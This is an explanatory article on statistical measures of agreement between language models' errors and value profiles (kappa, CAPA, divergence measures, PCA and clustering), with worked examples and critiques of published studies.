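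The same choices can even produce a kappa of zero. Suppose the researcher asks about each pair once and always lists the outcome that A prefers first. A then answers "first" 28 times out of 28 and B 22 times. Expected agreement is 1 × 22/28, which equals the observed agreement. The two would be equal whatever B preferred, because when one rater uses only one label, both equal the other rater's share of that label. Label counts depend on how the researcher orders the options, so they are a poor basis for judging whether agreement between preferences is surprising.

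In forced-choice experiments, kappa can correct for position bias that two models share. If both models answer "first" in 70% of presentations, chance agreement on single answers is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Subtracting 0.58 instead of 0.5 removes the agreement due to the shared bias. Averaging each model's answers over both orders of the options largely removes it too.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one rater copies another's answer with probability c, and otherwise answers independently with the same label frequencies, kappa equals c. A and B therefore agree as often as they would if B copied 57% of A's choices and tossed a coin for the rest. In fact, B matches A on 22 pairs and firmly reverses the other six, but kappa is the same for both patterns.

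### Error consistency and CAPA

Exam questions have correct answers, which makes a better estimate of chance agreement possible. Two models that both score 90% will often give the same answer just because both are right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a correction for this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), where they compared image classifiers with human observers. Their measure, error consistency, applies kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement comes from the two accuracies:

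expected = acc₁·acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂).

Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy match on 25% + 25% = 50%. An observed match of 82% is therefore what chance predicts for two models with 90% accuracy, which gives a score of 0. For two models with 50% accuracy, the same match is well above chance and gives a score of (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64.

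The corrected score still depends partly on accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that error consistency is undefined when both models are perfect and that it can't be high when their accuracies differ a lot. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 60% must differ in correctness on at least 30% of the questions, which caps their score at 0.29. The scores are also noisy. In simulations with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

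Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found two further gaps in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as a match, and it ignores how confident the models are. Their replacement is Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which takes three steps for multiple-choice questions:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and add up the products. This is the probability that one answer drawn from each model would match. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.

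2. For each model, average the probability that it assigns to the correct option, and call the results p̄₁ and p̄₂. Two independent models with these averages would agree on the correct option with probability p̄₁·p̄₂. CAPA assumes that they spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so for a question with k options they agree on a wrong one with probability (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1). The expected agreement is the sum of the two terms, with 1/(k − 1) averaged over the questions.

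3. Divide the excess by the largest possible excess, as in kappa: CAPA = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Goel and colleagues work through a case with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other model gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. Observed agreement is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, or 0.61 on average. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.105/0.495, or 0.21. Error consistency for the same answers is 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

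*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), which uses CAPA to compare a model's answers across languages, gives an example in which the measures differ further. Two raters choose among three answers on six questions. Both get the first five right and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Error consistency is again 1, Cohen's kappa is 0.71, and CAPA without probabilities is 0.43. CAPA stays above zero because both raters missed the same question.

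### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models' mistakes become more alike as models improve. From Hugging Face's public leaderboard, they took 130 models' answers to 11,828 questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 23 multiple-choice tasks in the Big-Bench Hard benchmark. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA scores with models in the same group from other developers. Grouping by accuracy limits the effect of the cap on CAPA for pairs with different accuracies, and excluding pairs from the same developer reduces the influence of shared lineage.

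Average CAPA rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It did so in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each. The rise was steeper among models with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Scores can be low, such as 0.04 between the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 between their instruction-tuned versions. The strongest models on the list, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, are far behind today's leading systems.

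CAPA can rise with confidence alone. If two models favour the same option on every two-option question and are right half the time, CAPA is 0.04 when both put 60% on their favourite and 0.96 when both put 99% on it. Goel and colleagues found the instruction-tuned models overconfident, which could have raised their CAPA. However, the upward trend remained when they replaced each model's probabilities with its single top answer, so confidence can't be the whole explanation. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' probabilities was noisy and showed no trend. This is odd, since they expected higher accuracy by itself to bring the probabilities closer together. One possible reason is that confident models' probabilities are much further apart when the models disagree.

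Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time with a simpler measure. They measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if wrong answers were chosen at random. For 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Their regression for HELM predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face data, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five points. The HELM result is the more useful confirmation because the Hugging Face data come from the leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used.

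Kim and colleagues also found that two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers know of no public connection between the two models. Leaving out pairs from the same developer may therefore not remove every pair with a common origin.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results outside exams. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. But a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, and the paper took the human range from earlier research on other forecasters.

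Surprising events are one case of a more general objection. Suppose half the questions on an exam are easy, so that every model has a 90% chance of answering each correctly, and half are hard, so that every model has a 10% chance. Each model scores 50% overall. Even if two models answer each question independently, they will match in correctness 82% of the time, and their error consistency will be 0.64. This error consistency comes entirely from the differences in difficulty between questions.

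*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) compares two statistical models of exam answers, one that treats all questions as equally hard and one that estimates a difficulty for each question. With the difficulties included, the excess correlations between language models shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues also examined difficulty by dividing the questions into bands according to the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same in every band, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. If they recomputed expected agreement within each band, this is decent evidence that difficulty does not explain all of the similarity. The test still doesn't account for questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, because CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly across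 the wrong options.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) replace that assumption with data. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. On average across ten benchmarks, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicts. The corrected score was about 0.17 for the pairs whose free-form texts had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar ones. It ranked model pairs much as CAPA does, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 on the eight benchmarks that allow the comparison. The baseline accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder, because it predicts how often both models are wrong from their overall error rates.

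These studies make it likely that stronger models' mistakes resemble each other more than their accuracy alone would predict. The size of the excess depends on the baseline, and a good part of it may come from the questions. The studies don't measure preferences directly, since two models could fail the same physics questions and still disagree about carbon taxes.

### Preferences have no answer key

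CAPA can't be applied to preferences without modification. Its first step works for any forced choice because it uses only the models' probabilities. The second step subtracts the expected agreement, which is calculated from the models' average probabilities of the correct option, p̄₁ and p̄₂. These averages don't exist for preferences, because no option is correct when a model chooses between, for example, a carbon tax and a rate rise.

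The simplest replacement is to set expected agreement to 0.5, but this gives 2 × agreement − 1 again and still counts the consensus items. Two models can agree on those items, as on the easy questions in the imaginary exam, without having anything in common beyond ordinary competence.

Another option is to treat someone's choices as the answer key. If the key is A's own ranking, A always matches it and error consistency is zero for any B, just as kappa was when A's favourite always came first. A human majority would work better, and the score would then measure whether two models depart from that majority on the same questions. But the score would also depend on which humans the researchers asked, especially for contested items. A more neutral approach would adapt Tieman and Markou's method, using the choices of all the other models to compute the expected agreement for each pair of outcomes.

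For preference judgments, Goel and colleagues suggest dividing negative CAPA scores by the largest possible shortfall below expected agreement, because CAPA often can't reach −1 even when two models disagree completely. This changes only the scale below zero, and the formula still uses p̄₁ and p̄₂. If expected agreement is 0.5, as with counterbalanced forced choices, total disagreement already gives −1 and the adjustment has no effect.

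### Comparing choice probabilities

Pairwise agreement records only which option each model picks more often. A model that picks the carbon tax 51% of the time therefore counts as agreeing with one that picks it 99% of the time and disagreeing with one that picks it 49% of the time. Researchers who have repeated answers or output probabilities can avoid this by comparing the probabilities directly.

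The simplest measure of disagreement is the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities of choosing the first outcome in each pair, averaged over the pairs. Probabilities of 51% and 99% differ by 0.48, and probabilities of 51% and 49% differ by 0.02.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is. For an option with probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain choice. If the models' probabilities are p and q, and m is their average, the divergence is

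JSD = H(m) − (H(p) + H(q))/2.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities to the options and 1 when each assigns 100% to a different option. If one model assigns 51% to an option and the other assigns 99%, the divergence is 0.27. If they assign 51% and 49%, it is 0.0003. Some papers report the square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.52 and 0.02 for these two cases.

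Jensen-Shannon divergence gives more weight to differences near certainty. If one model picks an option in 20 of 20 answers and another in 19, the divergence is about 14 times as large as when the counts are 10 and 11, though both pairs differ by one answer. This is reasonable if near-certain choices reflect firm commitments, but it also magnifies the effect of one stray answer. The mean absolute difference treats both cases alike and is easier to interpret.

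CAPA's observed agreement also uses probabilities, but it is a poor measure of the distance between them. If a model splits its answers 60 to 40, two answers drawn from it match only 52% of the time. The table shows the effect in the eight-outcome example, with utilities treated as Bradley-Terry strengths and results averaged over all 28 pairs.

| Comparison | Pairwise agreement | Match between single answers | Mean absolute difference |
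|---|---|---|---|
| A with itself | 100% | 74% | 0 |
| A with a copy whose utilities are doubled | 100% | 79% | 0.09 |
| A with B | 79% | 71% | 0.12 |
| A with B, after dividing all contested utilities by 30 | 79% | 73% | 0.004 |

Single answers from A match those of its doubled, more decisive copy more often than they match other answers from A. The mean absolute difference between A and itself is zero, as it should be for a distance. This measure also separates the last two rows, which pairwise agreement and rank correlation cannot do. In one row, A and B have clear and opposite preferences on the contested items, and in the other they have near-ties. But by this measure the doubled copy is almost as far from A as B is, although the copy prefers the same option as A in every pair. A researcher who wants to know whether two models favour the same outcomes should therefore report pairwise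 agreement as well.

Neither the mean absolute difference nor Jensen-Shannon divergence corrects for choices on which nearly all models agree. If two models both choose less poverty over an asteroid 99% of the time, their difference on that pair is zero, so a list with many such pairs will make any two competent models look similar. The choice probabilities of models A and B differ by an average of 12 percentage points over all 28 pairs, but by 31 points over the six pairs of contested items.

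## Grouping models by their value profiles

The scores described so far compare two models at a time, and 23 models make 253 pairs. To summarize so many comparisons, researchers draw maps that place similar models close together, or sort the models into groups. Both methods treat each model's value profile (its scores over a set of outcomes, policies or survey questions) as a single point. Both produce a map or a set of groups even from random numbers. The result also depends on which other points the researchers include, so the same models can look tightly grouped in one chart and scattered in another.

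### Standardising profiles and choosing a distance

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per item. Standardising a row removes the arbitrary offset and scale of one model's utilities, as before. Standardising a column means subtracting the item's average across models and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers need this when the items have different units, such as dollars and years.

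Standardising columns also removes whatever the models have in common. If every model assigns a utility of 2.2 to less poverty, subtracting the column's average leaves zero for each of them. The remaining profiles contain only departures from the average model, which add up to zero across models. If the m profiles have equal length, their pairwise cosine similarities average −1/(m − 1), or −0.25 for five models, even if the models originally agreed about nearly everything. A similarity matrix computed after this step therefore can't show that the models as a whole are alike.

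Researchers also have to choose a distance measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two profiles, √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²), and correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation. Like the average standard deviation, Euclidean distance puts model A further from its doubled copy (4.12) than from B (1.79), but correlation distance puts A closer to the copy (0) than to B (0.09).

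### Maps and trees

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to draw the map. It subtracts each column's average and then finds the direction in which the points spread out most. This direction is a weighted combination of the items, and a model's position along it is the weighted sum of its centred scores. The next component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each component is an eigenvalue λ of the table's covariance matrix, so a two-dimensional map shows a share of the total variance equal to

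(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

The map shows only two components, so two models can appear at the same point and still disagree about items that carry little weight in either component. The map can also exaggerate differences. With only A and B in the table, PCA returns a single component made up entirely of the four items on which they differ and puts the two models at opposite ends of it, although their cosine similarity is 0.91.

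Hierarchical clustering starts with every model as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. The merges form a tree, or dendrogram, and cutting the tree at some height gives a set of groups. Researchers must decide what "closest" means for groups with several members. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest pair of members, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward's method merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. The choice can change the result even with four models. If they sit at positions 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 on a line and the tree is cut into two groups, single linkage puts the first three together and leaves the fourth alone, while complete linkage makes two pairs.

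Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, went through the whole procedure with 14 questions about financial decisions. They asked each model every question 100 times, took its median answer, and compared the medians with those from a survey covering 53 countries. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The tree used correlation distance and average linkage. For the map, they standardised the answers, ran PCA, and found three groups with K-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves the centres. Three components held 79.2% of the variance. All the models fell into one group together with Tanzania, Georgia was alone in another, and the remaining 40 countries formed the third. (The counts vary within the paper. The tree has 48 countries and seven models, while the groups on the map add up to 42 countries and six models.)

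The models stand apart from the countries in these data mostly because of one kind of question. Eight of the 14 items are about lotteries, and these eight dominate the first component. The models tended to answer with the lottery's expected value, and on four of the eight their medians were identical. All eight can be answered with the same calculation, so that calculation counts eight times in the distance. The grouping may therefore reflect the models' habit of calculating more than their attitudes to money.

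### How many groups there are

The most common guide to the number of groups is the silhouette. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for a point deep inside a separate group and negative for a point that lies closer to another group than to its own. Researchers average s over all points and tend to pick the number of groups with the highest average.

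A high average silhouette doesn't prove that groups exist. Points spread evenly along a line score about 0.63 when cut in half. *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories* (2025) sorted 42 evaluations of stories by AI models and found a K-means silhouette of 0.420 for four groups and 0.418 for five. The paper adopted five, partly because they were easier to interpret, and treated 0.418 as confirmation of statistically significant groups. Ungrouped points in several dimensions would score lower than points on a line, so the groups may be real, but checking would require simulating such points.

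Silhouettes based on different distances aren't comparable either. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok chose correlation distance because its silhouette was 0.917, compared with about 0.552 for the alternatives. But correlation distance is proportional to the square of the Euclidean distance between standardised rows, and squaring exaggerates separation. If a point is twice as far from the nearest other group as from its own, its silhouette is 0.5, and squaring the distances raises it to 0.75. Squaring may therefore account for part of the higher score.

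The largest recent dispute over the number of groups concerns generated text, not utilities. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups on a PCA map, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 other models and 12 topics. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The first two principal components captured only 25 to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding program, and capturing 90% took 60 to 110 components.

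They then counted groups without first reducing the data to two dimensions. They fitted mixture models, which describe the data as a blend of round clusters, and chose the number of clusters using a criterion that favours a close fit but penalises extra clusters. HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparse ones, and the eigengap method uses a network that links each answer to its nearest neighbours. They also applied these methods to 2,150 time metaphors from 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues.

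| Method | New data, range over 12 topics | Metaphors from the earlier researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 |
| Eigengap | 4–23 | 4 |

None of these counts is two, which is good evidence against the original description. But the counts for the same 2,150 texts differ by a factor of ten, so they don't establish any other number. A mixture of round clusters needs several clusters to cover one elongated group, so its count can easily exceed the number of distinct ideas.

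The number of groups also doesn't show how large each one is. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in each of their own 750 time metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several comparisons. They summarise the labels as an effective number, the number of equally common comparisons that would have the same entropy. It was 6.2 over all the answers but only 1.9 among those that gave a single metaphor. One idea can therefore dominate even when there are dozens of clusters. Any count of groups is even less certain in a study of value profiles, which usually has about twenty models, compared with the hundreds of texts per topic in this study.

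Resampling shows how much a grouping depends on the data used. To test how much it depends on the choice of outcomes, a researcher draws 500 outcomes at random from a list of 500, with repeats allowed, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher regroups the models, repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and records how often each pair of models ends up together. It is reasonable to group two models together if they share a group in 95% of the runs, but not if they do so in only 55%. Similar outcomes should be included or left out together. *Artificial Finance*, for example, has eight similar lottery questions, so removing all eight is more informative than removing one.

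The same test applies to other features of a profile. *REGARD* (2026) grouped 19 models by how they answered questions about regions, using three scores for emotional tone and one for evasiveness, the share of answers that were generic. It labelled one group "evasive", but notes that the groups differ in evasiveness partly because that score was used to form them. Regrouping the models on tone alone would show how much of the grouping remains without it.

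Whether models group by developer can depend on which models are included. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) mapped the reasoning that models wrote before making strategic choices. Models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer, but the ratio fell to 1.0 without Anthropic's models, which were unusually close to one another.

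### Simulated politicians on a political map

Mazeika and colleagues used PCA to show where models stand in American politics. They wrote 150 policy proposals on subjects such as healthcare, education and immigration, and fitted each model's utilities from forced choices as before. They also had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 political entities, including individual politicians and party averages, then ran PCA on the models and the simulated entities together. The main component separated left from right. The models lay close together, and the researchers call their political values "highly clustered".

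A two-dimensional map can't fully support that description. PCA picks the directions in which the whole collection varies most. When dozens of simulated politicians with opposed platforms are added, those directions mostly reflect how the politicians differ, and differences among the models can disappear from the map.

Suppose a map contains four politicians and four models, which can differ in four independent directions. Two politicians score +5 and −5 on a left-right direction, and the other two score +3 and −3 on trust in institutions. Their other scores are zero. The models all score 3 on left-right and 0 on trust, but on farm subsidies and copyright they take the four possible combinations of +1 and −1. The first two principal components are then left-right and trust, which together account for 91% of the variance, and all four models land on the same point. If the researcher removes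 the politicians and runs PCA again, the components are farm subsidies and copyright, and the models sit at the corners of a square that fills the chart, even though their preferences haven't changed.

A map can therefore capture a high share of the variance, such as the 91% here, and still not show how the models differ. Distances in the full space are more informative. The average distance is 2.3 between two of these models and 6.6 between two of the politicians, so the models really are closer together, though far from identical.

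Extreme reference points make the gaps between models look small, even where models differ along the same line as politicians. On standardised profiles, two models with a correlation of 0.9 would be about a third as far apart as the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, whose correlation is 0.13. That distance might look minor on a chart scaled to include both politicians. If Llama exaggerates politicians' positions, the axis is longer than it would be with their real positions. Llama's simulations may also share patterns unrelated to the politicians, because one model produced them all.

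The map still shows that the models occupy a small region along the two main lines of disagreement, compared with the range of views that Llama attributes to American politicians. Judging whether the models agree on policy more generally would require the variance among them and the share of it that the two components capture, but Mazeika and colleagues give neither figure in their account of the map. Computing the components from the models alone and then adding the politicians would also show the models' own main disagreements against the same reference points.

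### Models on a map of countries

The World Values Survey asks people in about a hundred countries about topics such as religion, family, trust and tolerance. Its best-known summary is the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and autonomy. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the axes explain about 71% of the variance between societies. They may capture much less of the variance between models, because models could differ mainly on questions on which countries barely differ.

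Researchers can keep these axes fixed when they add models. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, standardises every item with the human respondents' means and standard deviations, then scores the models' answers in the same way. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the axes or move the other models, as it would in a PCA that includes the models.

In June 2026, The Economist gave the survey to 25 models and placed them on the map. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) describes the chatbots' orientation as similar overall and reports that all but one lie in the self-expression half. The exception is Talkie, which was trained only on texts from before 1931. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash lie beyond even Sweden. By contrast, *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), a technology investor's reading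 of the same chart, describes the models as far apart and says that the developer is a poor guide to a model's position. It gives the examples of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are close neighbours, and DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash, which lie at opposite ends of the traditional-secular axis.

Both descriptions can be true, because models in the same half of the map can still be far apart. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, provide coordinates for a different set of mostly smaller models. They asked 12 models ten questions from the survey and could place ten of the models on the map; the other two declined too many questions. All ten were on the self-expression side, yet their positions spanned 5.2 units from left to right and 5.7 from top to bottom. GPT-4o was 3.1 units from GPT-4o-mini, also an OpenAI model, and only 0.5 from Yi-6B, a Chinese model.

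These neighbours are not firm evidence about how much the developer matters. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one of the ten models, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, nearly the distance between the two OpenAI models. A few striking pairs also can't rule out a modest average effect of sharing a developer. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer gave the same answer on 76.8% of questions, compared with 72.2% for models from different developers. A gap that small would be hard to see on a map.

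Comparing models with countries also introduces a bias, because each country's point is an average over many people, and averages vary much less than individuals do. Many Swedes presumably lie further towards self-expression than the Swedish average, so a model beyond Sweden may hold a combination of views that is ordinary for one person. Comparing models with individual respondents would make them look less extreme. It would also give a fairer idea of how far apart two models are, since the natural comparison is with the distance between two people.

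## How the choice of outcomes changes measured similarity

The choice of outcomes can affect measured similarity more than the choice of formula. Models A and B from the eight-outcome example have a cosine similarity of 0.91 across all eight outcomes. Their similarity is 1 if we include only the four consensus items (less poverty, the saved child, the pandemic and the asteroid) and −1 if we include only the four contested items (the carbon tax, the death penalty, Japan's AI citizens and the rate rise).

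### Consensus items and contested items

In the cosine's numerator, the consensus items contribute 16.16 and the contested ones −0.80. Since the consensus items also make up about 95% of each squared length, the overall cosine is a weighted average of the two separate cosines:

0.91 = 0.953 × 1 + 0.047 × (−1).

The next table shows the effect of adding more items of either kind to the list. The added items have utilities as large as the original ones, and A and B rank all the contested items in opposite orders.

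| Consensus items | Contested items | Cosine | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.91 | 79% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 40 | 4 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.60 | 31% |
| 4 | 80 | 0.00 | 9% |

Adding outcomes that the models agree on quickly pushes both the cosine and pairwise agreement towards their maximum. Adding contested outcomes lowers the cosine much more slowly, and it takes about 80 of them to cancel the effect of four consensus outcomes. Pairwise agreement falls faster than the cosine because it doesn't depend on how far apart the utilities are.

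Published comparisons of values contain the same mixture. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) pits five values against each other (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) for 23 profiles of frontier models. Honesty beat autonomy in 98% of responses, helpfulness beat autonomy in 94%, and safety beat helpfulness in 86%. Safety against honesty came out at 51%. Two responses drawn at random from the pool would match 96% of the time on honesty against autonomy, but only 50% of the time on safety against honesty. (The pooled 51% could mean that about half the profiles firmly favour safety, or that every profile splits its answers.)

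Two models can also agree on most of a ranking but differ on what comes first. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) ranked ten values for eight models. All eight had universalism and security in their top three and either hedonism or power at the bottom, but four put universalism first and four put security first. If two models differ only in the order of their top two values, their Spearman correlation over the ten is 0.99. A user who has to trade security against universalism would see the two models disagree, even though their correlation is almost perfect.

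### Agreement between and within categories

The same arithmetic works for any division of a list into categories. The covariance between two models' utilities is the covariance of the category averages plus the average covariance inside the categories:

Cov(a, b) = Σₖ pₖ(āₖ − ā)(b̄ₖ − b̄) + Σₖ pₖ Covₖ(a, b).

Here pₖ is the share of outcomes in category k, āₖ and b̄ₖ are the two models' average utilities for that category, and Covₖ is the covariance between the two models' utilities across its outcomes.

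The eight outcomes fall into good news, policies and disasters, and both models give these categories average utilities of 2, 0 and −2. The covariance, multiplied by eight to match the earlier sums, is 15.36, the sum of a between-category part of 16 and a within-category part of −0.64. The correlation is 0.91 overall but −0.67 within categories. Two models that shared these category averages but had unrelated preferences within each category would have a correlation of about 0.94, which is higher than that of A and B.

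The 20 example outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues published are similarly mixed. Seven are gifts to the model, three are writing or editing tasks, two are jobs, and eight are events in the wider world. The carbon tax, the rate rise and Japan's AI citizens are clearly contested. Only three of the 190 possible pairs compare two of these contested outcomes. The asteroid appears in 19 pairs. Comparing $10 with $500,000 mainly tests whether a model prefers more money to less.

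A single extreme outcome can greatly change the correlation on a list this short. Suppose two models' utilities for the other 19 outcomes are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both models give the asteroid −3. Their Pearson correlation over the 20 outcomes is then 0.31, all of it due to the asteroid. On a list of 500 with only one asteroid, it would be 0.02. So no single catastrophe has much effect on the 500-outcome results. Those results could still depend heavily on how many outcomes are obviously good or bad, and the 20 examples may not have the same mix as the full list.

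Adaptive selection of pairs doesn't solve this, because an asteroid impact that loses most of its comparisons still gets a very low utility in every model's vector.

Mazeika and colleagues labelled outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds. They found that more capable models tended to disfavor coercive power more strongly, although some capable models were exceptions. This pattern probably adds to the similarity between categories, because if most strong models give these outcomes low utilities, their vectors become more alike even if the models disagree about the carbon tax.

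Categories of outcomes can also lower a similarity score. For example, models may interpret the "you" in "You receive a horse" differently. If one model rates all the gifts near the top and another treats them as irrelevant, their similarity drops because of a single difference in interpretation that affects every gift.

Measured similarity can depend heavily on the category, even when the models and method stay the same. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, with eight runs per prompt. The models answered freely instead of choosing between given options, so the results don't translate into utilities. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% for tools. The most common country made up only 31% of the answers in its category, and the most common virtue, honesty, made up 23%. Two answers drawn at random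 would match at least 90% of the time for trees, while for virtues, honesty alone would produce a match about 5% of the time. A study that asked only about trees would therefore find near-uniformity, and one that asked only about virtues would find much more variety.

### Outcomes that differ in quantity

Some outcome sets repeat the same good in different amounts. This helps estimate exchange rates but inflates similarity scores. Zhou and Ackerman did this for religions, animal species and countries, with outcomes such as saving one person or 1,000 people of a given religion. For each model and each group, they computed the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility. The correlation averaged 0.9998, and the lowest average for any model in any of the three domains was 0.9979.

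The 0.9998 figure describes each model separately, not the similarity between models. But if every model almost always prefers saving more members of the same group to saving fewer, any two models will agree on almost all of those comparisons. This agreement provides no information about which groups they prefer to save.

A small example shows how much the choice of outcomes can raise a similarity score. Suppose there are six outcomes, each saving one of three numbers of lives in either group X or group Y. Two models, C and D, both assign utilities of −2, 0 and 2 to the three numbers. Model C then adds 0.3 when the people belong to X and subtracts 0.3 when they belong to Y, and model D does the opposite. The Pearson correlation between their utilities is 0.93, and they agree on 80% of the pairs, but they disagree about which group to save whenever the number of lives is the same.

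Zhou and Ackerman's religion rankings show much the same pattern at their extremes. For all seven models, the three highest-ranked outcomes each save 1,000 people and the three lowest each save one. DeepSeek V3.2 ranks saving 1,000 Christians highest, at +2.49, and saving one Christian among its bottom three, at −2.57. A correlation over the whole religion list would mostly reflect how many people each outcome saves.

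The animal rankings are different because species can matter more than the number saved. Qwen3.6 Plus assigns a utility of 2.15 to saving one human and −1.94 to saving 60 cockroaches. Holding the number fixed would not remove all the easy agreement, since all seven models rank saving 60 humans at the top and saving one cockroach among their bottom three.

In the country rankings, some agreement between models seems to remain after accounting for the number of people saved. Every model's bottom three outcomes each save only one person, but for five of the seven models they include saving a Saudi, and for five they include saving a Russian. A researcher could measure this agreement properly by comparing models' utilities for saving the same number of people from each country, or by computing each model's exchange rates between countries and correlating them across models.

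### Two descriptions of the AI Values Dashboard

People have used the same public dataset to describe models as both different and similar. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks people, companies and countries by how often models choose them, and reports "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed". Parikh cites the dashboard for the finding that models "rank the world nearly identically".

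These descriptions may not conflict. The differences in Phan and colleagues' sentence could be between models or between the people, companies and countries that the models rank. If every model had the same favourite and least favourite, the models would clearly favour some of these over others without differing from each other. Parikh's claim is explicitly about models, but it includes no correlation, and "nearly identically" could mean 0.85 or 0.99.

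According to its method notes, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* displays rankings from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and its ranking of people also has data for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model sees every pair of items once in each order, gives a brief reason and then chooses. The researchers drop refusals, fit a Bradley-Terry model and convert the resulting strengths to Elo scores, the scale used to rate chess players. The conversion is linear, so it leaves Pearson correlations unchanged.

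The questions vary as well as the entities. The four questions about people cover whom the model would rather work for, whose growing influence it would welcome, whom it trusts to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. There are three questions about companies and two about countries. Two models could agree closely about whom to trust and less closely about whom to work for, so a single similarity score for "people" would average over different judgements.

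An important difference between two models may barely lower their correlation over a long list of outcomes. Suppose two models rank 100 people identically, except that one model moves its developer's chief executive from 80th place to first. Their Spearman correlation is still 0.96, even though they disagree about who comes first.

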